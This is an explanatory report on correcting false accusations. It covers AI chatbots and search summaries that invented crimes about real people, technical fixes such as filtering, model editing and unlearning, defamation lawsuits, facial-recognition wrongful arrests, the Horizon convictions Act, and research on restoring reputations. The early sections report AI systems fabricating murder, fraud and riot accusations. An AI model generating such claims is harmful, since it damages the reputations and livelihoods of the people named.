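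An AI system may cite a source that does not contain its false claim. James Keene, an American author who went undercover in a prison for the FBI, found false claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that each summary he complained of cited Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia page did not contain the false claims. Asking Wikipedia for a correction would therefore have been useless. The system may have attributed to Keene the life sentence of Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer he had informed on.

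Finding out whether a model has stored a claim is harder. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) proposes a test that uses several wordings to compare the probability a model assigns to a true fact about someone with the probabilities it assigns to plausible alternatives. In tests of 200 people and 15 models, larger models had stored more, and all models had stored more about people who appeared more often on the web. Ruth appears in one local news story, so she is at greater risk from a model retrieving that story or inventing claims about her than from a model having stored it.

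| Repair | Retrieved from a live page | Stored in the weights | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the source | Works once the system reads the new version | No effect on the existing weights | There is no false source to correct |
| Filter the output | Hides the claim | Hides the claim | Hides it only if the filter anticipates it |
| Edit the model | The page can reintroduce the claim | May replace it, often unreliably | May stop one recurring invention |
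| Unlearn the text | The page can reintroduce the claim | May suppress or remove it | No text to unlearn |
| Retrain without the text | The page can reintroduce the claim | Most reliable, if no copies remain in the data | A new model may invent something else |

Correcting the source is usually the easiest step, and an accurate page can also give AI systems with web access information to use instead of guessing. ChatGPT stopped repeating the false claim that Holmen was a murderer, and heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributed this to the chatbot's web access. But the old claim may remain in the model's weights and return when the user turns web search off.

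A filter blocks certain questions or answers. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said that it could block prompts but not correct the data, according to heise online. Filters can also block accurate information. Browning (2026), in *Libel by Chatbot?*, discusses Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had described as guilty in a bribery scandal in which he was the whistleblower. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name. This stopped it from repeating the accusation, but also from giving accurate information about him or anyone else called Brian Hood.

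Model editing changes selected weights in a model to replace one fact with another. For example, an edited model might complete "The finding against Ruth was" with "cancelled". Earlier research reported success rates of around 96%, but *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found a rate of 38.5% under more realistic conditions. Much of the gap arose because earlier tests had fed the model parts of the correct answer as it wrote. The methods also failed badly after about 1,000 successive edits, which is few for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

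### What unlearning can achieve

Unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training data without retraining the whole model. Exact unlearning should produce the same model as training from scratch without that data, allowing for the randomness of training. Most methods only approximate this. *SoK* (2025), an overview of the field, describes several. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the unwanted text less likely. Negative preference optimisation also pushes the model away from that text, but more gently, to limit damage to the model's other abilities. A third method disrupts the model's internal representation of the subject.

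Researchers often test unlearning methods on invented people. In the TOFU benchmark, they train a model on facts about 200 fictitious authors, make it unlearn some of those authors, and compare it with a model that was never trained on them. The second model shows how the first should behave after unlearning. No one has such a comparison for a real person in a commercial model.

The results give little reason to promise anyone that unlearning has removed a claim from a model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) tested models that were compressed after unlearning, as developers commonly do to make models cheaper to run. Before compression, the models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and afterwards they retained 83%. *PrivUn* (2026) also describes "shallow forgetting" of private data.

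*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that some unlearning tests supply so much information that they teach the model the fact again, and that results vary greatly from task to task. A failed test may therefore understate what unlearning achieved, and neither a pass nor a failure is good evidence about Ruth's case.

Even when unlearning succeeds, the model may make something up about Ruth when it should respond that it has no information about her. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) refers to this risk in its title. The unlearning achieves nothing if the model picks up the old story again from the web.

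Retraining from scratch removes the doubt over whether the text still affects the weights, but *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality* (2026) calls it "often computationally infeasible". *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) proposes an exact method that needs less computation. The developer logs each step of training, then returns to a version saved before the model saw the text and repeats the later steps without it. This works only if the developer kept the logs and a suitable saved version. Companies train new models regularly, so they could also keep a list of withdrawn claims and exclude them from the next model's training data. This would take little extra work, but it would not fix the current model, and the companies would also have to find reposts and paraphrases of the same story.

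### Defamation suits in the United States

People have also sued AI companies for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) counted nine such claims in the United States by June 2026. None of the suits described here has produced a judgment requiring a company to pay.

OpenAI won an early defamation suit over ChatGPT's output, which had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. According to the law firm Jones Walker, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 that the output could not reasonably be understood as stating facts in the circumstances, as the journalist knew that ChatGPT made things up and had read several warnings. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, calls these grounds narrow because many users do not know the risk.

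Keene's case tests that limit. On 14 September 2026, federal judge Thomas Durkin in Illinois let his claims over three AI Overviews proceed. Google argued that it warns users of possible mistakes and that they could check the linked page. Durkin held that the parties disputed whether a warning had appeared, and that someone who looks up a person on Google wants factual information. The claim over a fourth statement, that Keene "was convicted of drug trafficking", did not go forward. Keene had pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs, though the conviction was later expunged.

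Keene first complained to Google in May 2025, and says the company apologised. In October 2026 he amended his suit to allege that false Overviews had continued until late September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). If he is right, Google had not permanently fixed the problem 16 months after his first complaint.

Notice is also central to conservative activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google, because public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Starbuck first alerted Google in December 2023, and wrote to its legal department in July and August 2025. He then recorded 22 outputs between August and October. Four included the claim that he took part in the 2021 Capitol riot, and others included accusations of rape, stalking and shooting a man in the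 leg. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused on 24 July to dismiss the case, though Delaware requires only that success be conceivable at this stage.

Because those accusations vary, fixing the problem and applying the law are both difficult. A filter for false claims about the Capitol riot would not have caught the claim about the shooting. Google can argue that it could not have known about an accusation its system had not yet made, and Starbuck can answer that it knew the system kept inventing crimes about him. Some of his evidence is weak. His figure of 2,843,917 people who saw false statements came from Google's AI, and his case depends on that AI being unreliable.

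Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot that also said he was at the riot. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) says he dropped the case, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) calls it settled. Both can be true, since plaintiffs normally withdraw a suit as part of a settlement.

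The lawsuit most relevant to Ruth is Sergii Grybniak's. The US financial regulator accused him of fraud in a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale but never ruled that he had committed fraud, and he settled without admitting fraud. He is suing Google and X because their AI systems allegedly reported that a court had ruled he committed fraud. An AI system could likewise misreport the accusation against Ruth as a ruling, even if its source was accurate.

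Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026), written in June, found that early plaintiffs were struggling, but the rulings for Starbuck and Keene have since improved the outlook a little. The law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer argue in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what others post, does not protect AI-generated content. Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss the case. Ruth is a private person, so she would usually have to prove only negligence, but she would still need to show that someone else saw the statement.

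In Germany, the Munich Regional Court issued a temporary injunction in 2026 to stop Google's AI Overviews from falsely linking two publishers to scams, and held Google directly responsible, according to UTS (2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google is contesting the ruling. An early injunction suits someone who mainly wants the statement to stop. American courts seldom grant one before trial in a defamation case because the Constitution protects free speech.

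### Tracing one false flag through its copies

Ruth's agency should do as much of this work as it can, since it caused the error and knows where it sent the finding. The order below starts with the organisations that supply data to others.

1. **The agency.** Get a dated letter saying that she did not commit fraud and owes nothing. Ask for a list of everyone who received the finding, and ask the agency to send each of them the correction. It should also correct any list it published.
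2. **The debt collector.** Ask it to confirm in writing that it has closed the account and whether it sold the debt. If it did, send the letter to the buyer.
3. **Credit bureaus.** Check all three files, dispute the debt wherever it appears, and name the employers and lenders who should receive the correction.
4. **Background-check firms and data brokers.** Request the file, dispute the finding, and use any right to deletion. Ask each company where it bought the information.
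5. **Fraud registers.** Ask which registers the agency or her bank reported to. In the UK, she would request her Cifas record and note the six-month limit for going to the ombudsman.
6. **News sites.** Send the agency's letter and ask for a correction in the headline as well as the text. Look for other sites that reposted the story.
7. **Search engines.** Once the page has changed, ask the search engine to refresh its result. In Europe, request delisting too.
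8. **AI systems.** Ask about her in several wordings, with web search on and off. Save the whole conversation, with the date and any sources cited, and report false answers to the company.
9. **A second check.** Repeat the search after three months and again after a year, because companies buy new data and release new models.

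## Clearing people who were wrongly arrested or convicted

Ruth never faced a criminal charge. If the agency had sent her file to a prosecutor, she might also have had a mugshot, fingerprints in a police database and a conviction for fraud. The caseworker could not have erased any of these. Only prosecutors, courts, legislatures and officials with the power to pardon can clear someone of a crime, and most of the ways they do it don't establish whether the person was innocent.

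### Which outcomes declare innocence

Prosecutors drop charges for many reasons, such as learning that the police arrested the wrong person or losing a witness, and the court file can look the same in both cases. They can sometimes bring the charge again. An acquittal is more final, but it means only that the prosecution failed to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

Someone with a conviction can ask a court to quash it, usually called vacating it in American courts. In the United States, vacating a conviction often revives the original charge. Levy (2026), in *National Registry*, gives the example of Raymond Gaines, who was convicted of murder in Massachusetts in 1976. A court vacated his conviction in 2022, but prosecutors did not dismiss the charges until October 2025.

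Other authorities may also keep acting on a conviction after the person has been exonerated. Subramanyam Vedam spent more than 40 years in prison in Pennsylvania for murder before he was exonerated in October 2025. Immigration officers immediately detained him for deportation, relying on a request from the time of his conviction, according to The Charles Smith Blog's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026). An appeals board vacated the deportation order four months later.

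A pardon lifts some or all of the penalties of a conviction, but in many places the conviction itself remains. Officials pardon guilty people too, so a pardon declares innocence only if innocence is the stated reason. A pardon can also come very late. Sherman Townsend left a Minnesota prison in 2007, after the man who had identified him as a burglar admitted to committing the burglary himself, but Townsend did not receive a full pardon until 2025.

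California offers people who were arrested but not convicted a finding of factual innocence, which explicitly declares them innocent. The applicant must show that there is no reasonable cause to believe they committed the offence. If they succeed, the police seal the arrest record and destroy it three years after the arrest. Illinois issues similar certificates of innocence to people whose convictions have been overturned.

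Expungement only hides or destroys a record. Guilty people can often get it for old or minor offences, so it is not evidence of innocence. It can also destroy the proof that the authorities made a mistake, so applicants should first get certified copies of the papers that ended the case.

| Outcome | Does it declare innocence? | Usual effect on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped charges | No | The arrest stays on file |
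| Acquittal | No | The arrest and trial stay on file |
| Quashed conviction | Not usually | The conviction goes, but other papers may remain |
| Pardon | Only if innocence is the stated reason | The conviction often remains, with the pardon noted |
| Finding of factual innocence | Yes | In California, police seal and later destroy the arrest record |
| Certificate of innocence | Yes | In Illinois, the holder can have the case expunged |
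| Expungement | No | The authorities seal or destroy their own records |

Illinois created its certificates of innocence in 2008. According to Injustice Watch, a Chicago newsroom, they also entitle people to state compensation, capped at just under $300,000 for those who spent 14 years or more in prison. Applicants typically must show a judge that they are more likely innocent than not. Kevin Jackson, who spent 23 years in prison, wants a certificate to show to employers and to police at traffic stops.

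Prosecutors in Cook County, which includes Chicago, now oppose a much larger share of these applications than they used to. They objected to 25% of those from people exonerated during the previous chief prosecutor's second term, excluding a large group of cases involving one corrupt police sergeant. Under Eileen O'Neill Burke, who took over in December 2024, they have objected to 82% of those on which they have taken a position. Burke says certificates are for people with "concrete, irrefutable evidence" such as DNA, because failing to prove a case a second time does not make the defendant innocent.

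She is right about that, but the law sets a lower standard, and only about 12% of the county's known wrongful convictions involved DNA. Judges have refused just three certificates to people cleared in the past five years. So far the objections have mainly caused delay. Contested cases took nearly a year on average, compared with about six months for uncontested ones. A demand for physical proof would be especially hard on people convicted because of a computer error, such as a postmaster accused of stealing money that was never missing, because they have no DNA to test.

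A state appeals court has since ruled that some exonerated people should get certificates automatically, according to The 21st Show's *What do we owe Illinoisans who were unjustly convicted of crimes?*

### Arrests after a false face match

No official count exists of people wrongly arrested in the United States because police relied on facial recognition. Yu and Wessler, lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), listed 14 earlier in 2026, and the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15 in June. The ACLU's list of states with such arrests did not include Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024, so there are at least 16. The true number is probably higher, because defendants do not always find out that police used the technology. In one of the 14 cases, Maryland police applied for a warrant without telling the court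 they had used facial recognition.

The two best-known cases involved short detentions. Detroit police held Robert Williams for 30 hours in January 2020 over a shop theft. The city later paid him $300,000 in the settlement that also required the review of old cases. The county prosecutor apologised and said he could have the case and his fingerprints expunged. Randal Reid spent nearly a week in jail in Georgia in 2022, on a Louisiana warrant for stealing luxury purses, and received $200,000. There are no reports that either man lost his job. It is unclear what happened to their mugshots or to Reid's arrest record.

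People held in jail for months lost much more. Kimberlee Williams, the woman in the Maryland case, lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland. She spent six months in jail and lost her job. The ACLU of Maryland has asked the police departments involved to make amends. Jalil Richardson, a father of ten from North Carolina, spent nearly three months in jail over a car theft in Florida and lost his job and home, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. Public accounts of both cases cover these losses much more than the arrest records or mugshots.

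Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, was in custody for about six months after an alleged facial recognition match falsely linked her to bank thefts in North Dakota. The match may not account for all of that time, since she spent several months in a Tennessee jail while authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. She came home to find she had lost her residence, car and other belongings, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). She is suing for $10 million.

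Prosecutors dropped the charges against Lipps after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she was in Tennessee. Osorio showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the false cheque. Kimberlee Williams had social media posts tagged to Oklahoma. This evidence existed before the arrests, and a detective could have checked it in far less time than these people spent in jail. A rule could require police who arrest someone on a face match to investigate any alibi within a few days.

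The police do not always accept that the software was to blame. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office said that facial recognition was only one tool in Richardson's case and that the victim had picked him out of a line-up, according to Common Dreams. But the software selects people who resemble the suspect, so a witness may well pick the person it found over strangers who look less like the suspect. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests in which this happened.

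A line-up also played a part in the arrest of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. In August 2024 police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. He spent a night in jail. He borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to pay his bond, and he lost income during the months of prosecution that followed. The prosecutor eventually dropped the charges and the authorities wiped the arrest record. When he sued in June 2026, his mugshot was still online, people in his community still asked him about the case, and no police agency had apologised. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July, names among the defendants a sergeant who ran or oversaw face searches for other police forces.

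An expungement order binds the public bodies it covers, but generally not a website that copied an arrest photograph. Even the police may not fully comply. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) describes a man she calls "Nick", whom the Jacksonville sheriff's officers wrongly implicated. A judge ordered his case expunged, but a police report that should have been removed remained. His losses came to $45,000.

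Arrests across state lines are even harder to erase. Reid's arrest could have left records in Georgia, where police held him, and in Louisiana, where the warrant came from. A court in one state cannot normally order police in another to delete records, so he might have to apply in both.

### People who were never convicted

None of the people in these face-match cases were convicted, so most laws written for exonerated people don't cover them. According to the National Registry of Exonerations' *Compensation for Exonerees* (2025), 39 states and the District of Columbia had compensation laws by March 2025, and most required a felony conviction followed by imprisonment. Kimberlee Williams's six months in jail would not count under such a law because she was awaiting trial, although someone who served one month after a wrongful conviction might qualify.

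She could sue, but a lawsuit usually requires proof that officials acted unlawfully, whereas the compensation laws generally require only proof of innocence. In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge, S. Chad Meredith, held that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective immunity. The detective denies wrongdoing, and Osorio still has to prove his case.

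People in Britain face a similar gap, including the postmasters who were charged but never convicted. In England, the police normally keep a record of an arrest even if no charge follows. The person arrested can ask them to delete it, for instance because of a proven alibi, but the police decide whether to do so.

When prosecutors drop a case because the police arrested the wrong person, they could say so in writing and start the expungement themselves. However, everyone whose charges ended without such a statement might then look guilty. Courts face the same problem with acquittals, and it is a good reason not to rank defendants by how innocent they seem. The objection is weaker when bank records show that the suspect was in another state, so the authorities could limit the statement to mistaken identity and similar errors that documents can prove.

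### Quashing hundreds of convictions

When many convictions depend on one faulty system, courts can review them one by one or a legislature can quash them together. Britain tried both for the Horizon prosecutions. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled on appeals by 42 postmasters. It quashed the convictions of 39, including Butoy, and upheld those of the other three because Horizon evidence had not been essential to their prosecutions. By spring 2024 the courts had quashed fewer than 100 of the convictions, according to Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little*, and hundreds remained.

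On 10 January 2024, the government promised legislation (Evennett, 2024, *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill*). The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act took effect 19 weeks later, on 24 May, and quashed every conviction that met its criteria. *Post Office (Horizon) Convictions Quashed* (2024), the government's announcement, lists the criteria. The Post Office or public prosecutors must have brought the case, for an offence such as theft, fraud or false accounting. The alleged offence must date from between 1996 and 2018 and relate to work in a branch that used Horizon. The Act covered England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and also provided for deleting police cautions, formal warnings given to people who admit an offence. Scotland passed a separate law soon afterwards, and McCallum describes the bill in *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Bill*.

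Nobody had to apply to have their conviction quashed under the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*. The Act's official notes explain that officials were meant to be able to check convictions against the criteria without using any judgement. Otherwise, civil servants would have been deciding who was guilty.

The main argument for the Act is that appeals were too slow. The courts had quashed fewer than 30 convictions a year since the first successful appeals in December 2020. If 700 remained, clearing them at that pace would have taken more than 23 years, and even at five times that pace it would have taken almost five. Many postmasters were already old. The Act also covered people who had lost their papers or wanted nothing more to do with the courts.

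Lawyers had two main objections. Tierney (2024), in *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, sympathises with the Act's purpose but argues that Parliament "crossed a constitutional line" by doing the courts' job. If a majority in Parliament can cancel convictions it considers unjust, a later majority could do the same for its political allies. The official notes describe the Act as "wholly exceptional" and deny that it sets a constitutional precedent, but a future government could still cite the Act as one. *Post Office ‘precedent’ worries solicitors* (Law Society of Ireland, 2024) reports that the solicitors' professional body in England and Wales was also worried about precedent.

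The Act's defenders can reply that Parliament was following the courts, since the High Court had found Horizon unreliable in 2019. That makes the Act less alarming than one that contradicted the judges. Parliament also respected the Court of Appeal's decisions by leaving out convictions that court had already considered. The odd result was that a postmaster who appealed early and lost kept the conviction, while one with a similar case who never appealed was cleared.

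The other objection is that the Act cleared some guilty people. Guildhall Chambers' *When I Use a Word, It Means Just What I Want* (2024) refers to a "factually guilty minority", but nobody knows how large it is. The Court of Appeal upheld the convictions in three of the 42 cases it decided in 2021, or about 7%. At that rate, 50 people out of 700 would be guilty. This is a very rough guide, because people with strong cases may have appealed first, and a conviction that a court upholds can still be wrong.

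Even if the Act cleared about 50 guilty people, leaving some 650 innocent people with convictions for years seems much worse. Most of the guilty had probably served their sentences already, and the government required anyone claiming the compensation for convicted postmasters to sign a statement of innocence. But an Act that clears everyone gives an innocent postmaster no judgment about her own case to show a suspicious neighbour.

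Courts can also dismiss many convictions at once without a new law. In 2017, the highest court in Massachusetts considered more than 20,000 drug cases involving a state chemist who had falsified test results. It gave prosecutors 90 days to identify the convictions they could prove again without her work. Prosecutors gave up more than 21,000 cases, which the courts then dismissed. Defendants did not have to appeal individually, and judges kept control of the outcome.

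This model seems better where prosecutors still have their files and are willing to review them honestly. It would have worked less well for the Horizon cases, because the Post Office had brought many of the prosecutions itself and few postmasters would have trusted it to say which convictions were sound. The Act was probably justified for that reason, but much of the delay that made it necessary was avoidable. If the courts had required prosecutors in 2021 to defend or abandon every Horizon conviction, Parliament might have had few left to quash.

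### What exoneration registries count

The main source of figures on exonerations in the United States is the National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three universities that covers cases since 1989. Its latest annual report, as quoted by The Charles Smith Blog, found 97 exonerations in 2025, the lowest total in an annual report since 2013. That number will rise as researchers find more cases. The total for 2024 has already risen from 147 to 158.

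The 147 people in the National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025) had lost an average of 13.5 years each. By December 2025, the Registry had recorded 3,754 exonerations and more than 34,924 lost years since 1989, or about nine years per person. According to its 2025 guide to compensation, about 1,785 people had received money from a state scheme, a civil case or both, a little more than half of the exonerees convicted in state courts. About 14% of applicants to state schemes were unsuccessful, many because they could not prove their innocence to the standard the law required.

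The Registry includes only people who were convicted and later officially declared innocent or relieved of all the legal consequences, according to Wrongful Convictions Blog's *The National Registry of Exonerations Releases Grim, Eye-Opening Report* (2021). This excludes everyone in the facial-recognition cases above. It also excludes innocent people still trying to overturn a conviction, so a low total can mean either fewer mistakes or fewer successful challenges. The count of lost years leaves out time in jail before trial. The Registry lists many mass exonerations separately, so its headline figures understate how many people a single fault can affect.

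Computer errors are also hard to find in the Registry, because its main categories for the causes of wrongful convictions, such as false confessions and misleading forensic evidence, do not include faulty software. In 31 of the 97 cases from 2025, no crime had taken place, as in many Horizon prosecutions, but a researcher would have to read individual cases to find out whether a computer had produced the accusation.

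Guilty pleas to minor charges are probably the largest gap in clearing people who were wrongly convicted. Houston prosecutors discovered that scores of people had pleaded guilty to drug possession before the laboratory tested the substances, which turned out not to be illegal drugs. Nearly 140 people were cleared over four years. An innocent person may plead guilty because that is the quickest way out of jail, or because a trial would cost far more than the fine.

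Suppose a prosecutor had offered Ruth a small fine in exchange for pleading guilty to a minor fraud charge. She did not know how the agency's program worked, and its figures came from her own employer, so she might well have accepted. Lawyers who investigate wrongful convictions have little time for cases without a prison sentence. Most compensation laws would exclude her because she had not gone to prison, and some would also count the guilty plea against her. Unless someone reopened her case, she would never appear in the Registry.

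The Houston cases were discovered because the laboratory tested the samples even after the defendants had pleaded guilty. A benefit agency that finds a fault in its software could similarly give prosecutors and defence lawyers a list of everyone it referred for prosecution because of that fault, including those who pleaded guilty.

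## Restoring a person's reputation

Even if Ruth gets every record corrected, her neighbours will still have heard that she stole from the benefit office, and the shop owner will still remember letting her go. Correcting a record changes what strangers can find out about her, but does much less to change the minds of people who already know about the accusation.

### Why a withdrawn accusation can linger

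False information often continues to shape people's judgements after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In the classic experiment, people read that a warehouse containing flammable chemicals has burned down, then learn that there were no chemicals. Many can repeat this correction but still blame the chemicals when asked what caused the fire. One explanation is that people prefer a wrong explanation to none, and the correction removes the cause of the fire without supplying another.

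Nyhan and Reifler, in *Displacing misinformation about events*, applied this idea to a person's reputation. In October 2012 they showed 1,000 Americans short news items about an invented state senator who had suddenly resigned. One group learned only that he had resigned. Another also read a rumour linking the resignation to a bribery investigation. A third group read the rumour, the senator's denial and a letter from prosecutors saying they were not investigating him. The last group read all of this and also learned that he had actually resigned to become president of a university.

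On a six-point scale, the rumour lowered people's opinion of the senator by 0.58 points. The denial and the prosecutors' letter recovered only a third of that, leaving him 0.39 points below his rating among people who had never heard the rumour. When people also learned that he had really resigned to take a new job, the difference disappeared. Belief that he had taken bribes followed the same pattern. The flattering new job may itself have improved his ratings, though that would not explain why people thought him less corrupt. Even people who learned the real reason thought it "somewhat likely", on average, that he had resigned because of a bribery investigation.

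A false accusation can lower people's opinion of someone for days after it is refuted. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, analysed two experiments in which 437 and 517 Americans read mock social media posts about invented candidates. Participants rated candidates who had faced a refuted accusation lower than candidates who had never been accused. The average gap was at first about half its standard deviation across participants (d of about 0.5). The effect size fell to 0.27 within half an hour and was still 0.27 two days later. The gap remained when the researchers counted only cases in which people remembered the posts correctly, so forgetting does not explain it.

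In other experiments, clearing someone fully restored their reputation. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015), in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher’s Credibility?*, told participants that a university ethics committee wanted a scientist to retract an article, and later that the allegations against him were false. In the larger of their two studies, with 358 people, his average rating on a scale from −5 to +5 was 0.38 after the accusation and 2.47 after the exoneration. A comparable scientist whom nobody had accused scored 2.27.

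Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn't he?*, ran three experiments with about 300 people each. Participants read that a man called John had slept with his best friend's wife, kicked his dog in the head, or cut down his neighbours' tree. Once retracted, the claims about the affair and the tree left no detectable damage. The claim about the dog lowered John's likeability by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, and about a fifth of that drop remained after the retraction. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies covering 6,527 people and found that misinformation still had a small effect on average after it was corrected (a correlation of −0.05).

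Withdrawing an accusation therefore seems to repair most of the damage among people who hear about the withdrawal. Ruth may fare worse, because participants in these experiments usually read the correction within minutes, whereas many of her neighbours may never see one. Mickelberg and colleagues also suggest that a false claim may have a more lasting effect when it fits what people already believe. They cite an experiment in which a corrected claim about a politician's donations continued to hurt him only among supporters of the other party. Someone who already thinks benefit claimants cheat may likewise keep holding the accusation against Ruth, though none of these experiments tested that.

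### What makes a correction work better

The senator's case suggests that the agency should give the true cause of its error. If it says only that it has cancelled the finding, a neighbour may wonder why it accused Ruth and suspect that she got off on a technicality. If it says that its program mishandled fortnightly pay, the neighbour has an answer. This may not be enough. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) notes that an alternative explanation weakens the effect but often does not eliminate it.

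Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim, and less well when that source was credible, when people heard the claim several times, or when the correction came late. All three disadvantages apply to Ruth, because a government agency accused her, other organisations repeated the accusation, and the agency took eleven months to withdraw it. But the agency's withdrawal of its own claim should carry more weight than a denial from her.

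Readers should learn who is making the correction before they read it. Hey and colleagues gave 435 people a fictitious news report that contained a claim and a retraction, and attributed each to a journalist or a blogger. A retraction from a journalist was more effective, but only when readers knew the source in advance. An agency's letter should therefore identify the sender at the top, not just in the signature.

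### How people treat those who have been exonerated

People who have served time for a crime they did not commit face stigma even when people know a court has cleared them. Clow and Leach, in *After innocence*, compared attitudes towards wrongly convicted people, actual offenders and people in general. *Just as I Expected* (2026) summarises research showing that people want more distance from exonerees than from others and view them more negatively. One reason may be that the public does not trust the exoneration process, according to *Psychological impact of being wrongfully accused of criminal offences*, a literature review.

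The Psychologist, a British magazine, suggests other reasons for the negative attitudes in Clow and Leach's study. The students who took part may have assumed that exonerees were guilty of something else, or that prison had corrupted them. More proof of innocence would not counter the second assumption, because the exonerees really did go to prison. The magazine also reports that someone wrote "child killer" in the dirt on Kirk Bloodsworth's truck after DNA tests cleared him in 1993 of killing a nine-year-old girl.

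The stigma probably affects jobs and housing. Kukucka, Applegarth and Mello (2020), in *Do exonerees face employment discrimination similar to actual offenders?*, asked 78 hiring professionals to assess a job application that was identical except that the applicant was an exoneree, an ex-offender or someone with no criminal history. According to a post by one of the researchers, collected by Altmetric, employers rated both the exoneree and the ex-offender less favourably than the applicant with no criminal history. Only about 26 participants saw each version, so the study gives little indication of how large the difference is. Hamovitch, Zannella and colleagues, in *You Are Not the Tenant I Am Looking For*, analysed landlords' written replies to wrongly convicted people looking for a home.

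How people see exonerees depends partly on why they were wrongly convicted. According to Palo Alto University's *Guilty after proven innocent*, a summary of a 2018 study, people saw exonerees who had falsely confessed as less intelligent, more mentally ill and more likely to be guilty, and were less willing to support services for them. A guilty plea may do less harm. Olson, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, asked 225 people about a fictional exoneree and found no difference between one who had pleaded guilty and one convicted by a jury. Perhaps people understand that an innocent person might accept a plea bargain, but cannot imagine confessing to a crime they did not commit. These findings are encouraging for postmasters who pleaded guilty, but less so for any who also signed a confession.

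An apology may help too. In *Examining the effects of apology and compensation on participants' perceptions of exonerees*, participants read about an exoneree's release from prison. They thought better of exonerees who had received an apology, felt more sympathy for them and were more willing to help them. Compensation had little effect. Readers can see from an apology that the authorities accept the blame, but they might see a payment as a settlement to avoid a trial.

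Most of these studies measure what participants say about a stranger described in a short text. Participants may want to appear fair, whereas an employer with fifty applications does not have to explain rejecting one. In *The Stigma of Wrongful Conviction Differs for White and Black Exonerees*, Faison, Smalarz and colleagues (2023) expected participants to judge Black exonerees more harshly than white ones, but found the opposite. That result does not show that Black exonerees have an easier time finding work.

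### What changes when a record disappears

Economists have studied real earnings and borrowing after a record disappears. Most of the records in their studies were accurate.

The most hopeful result comes from Michigan, where people can ask a court to expunge certain convictions. Prescott and Starr (2020), in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, found that within a year of an expungement, wages were on average more than 22% higher than the person's earlier wage trend would have predicted. Most of the gain came from unemployed people finding jobs and people with very little work finding steadier or better-paid work. But only 6.5% of those eligible obtained an expungement within five years.

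However, *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (Agan, Garin and colleagues, 2024) found that several measures that remove records from background checks did not, on average, improve people's employment or earnings. One of these measures was Pennsylvania's automatic sealing of records of cases that did not lead to a conviction, according to The Clean Slate Initiative's *New Research on the Labor Market Impacts of Clearing Non-Conviction Records*.

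Much of the disagreement probably comes from who gets their record cleared. People often apply for an expungement because they have decided to look for work, and some would have found it anyway. For example, a man who earns $6,000 a year might apply for an expungement when he starts looking for a better job. If his earnings rise to $7,200 but would have risen to $7,000 without the expungement, it added $200. Simply comparing his earnings before and after would attribute the full $1,200 increase to the expungement.

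In *Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions*, Agan, Garin and colleagues (2023) studied the effects of a 2014 California law that allowed courts to reduce some felonies to misdemeanours. Public defenders worked through many of the cases in a nearly random order, without waiting for requests. People who had probably requested a reduction did better at work afterwards, but the larger group who had not asked saw no benefit, even when some of them were told about the change. According to a Cato Institute research brief, employment among the likely applicants had already risen before their records changed.

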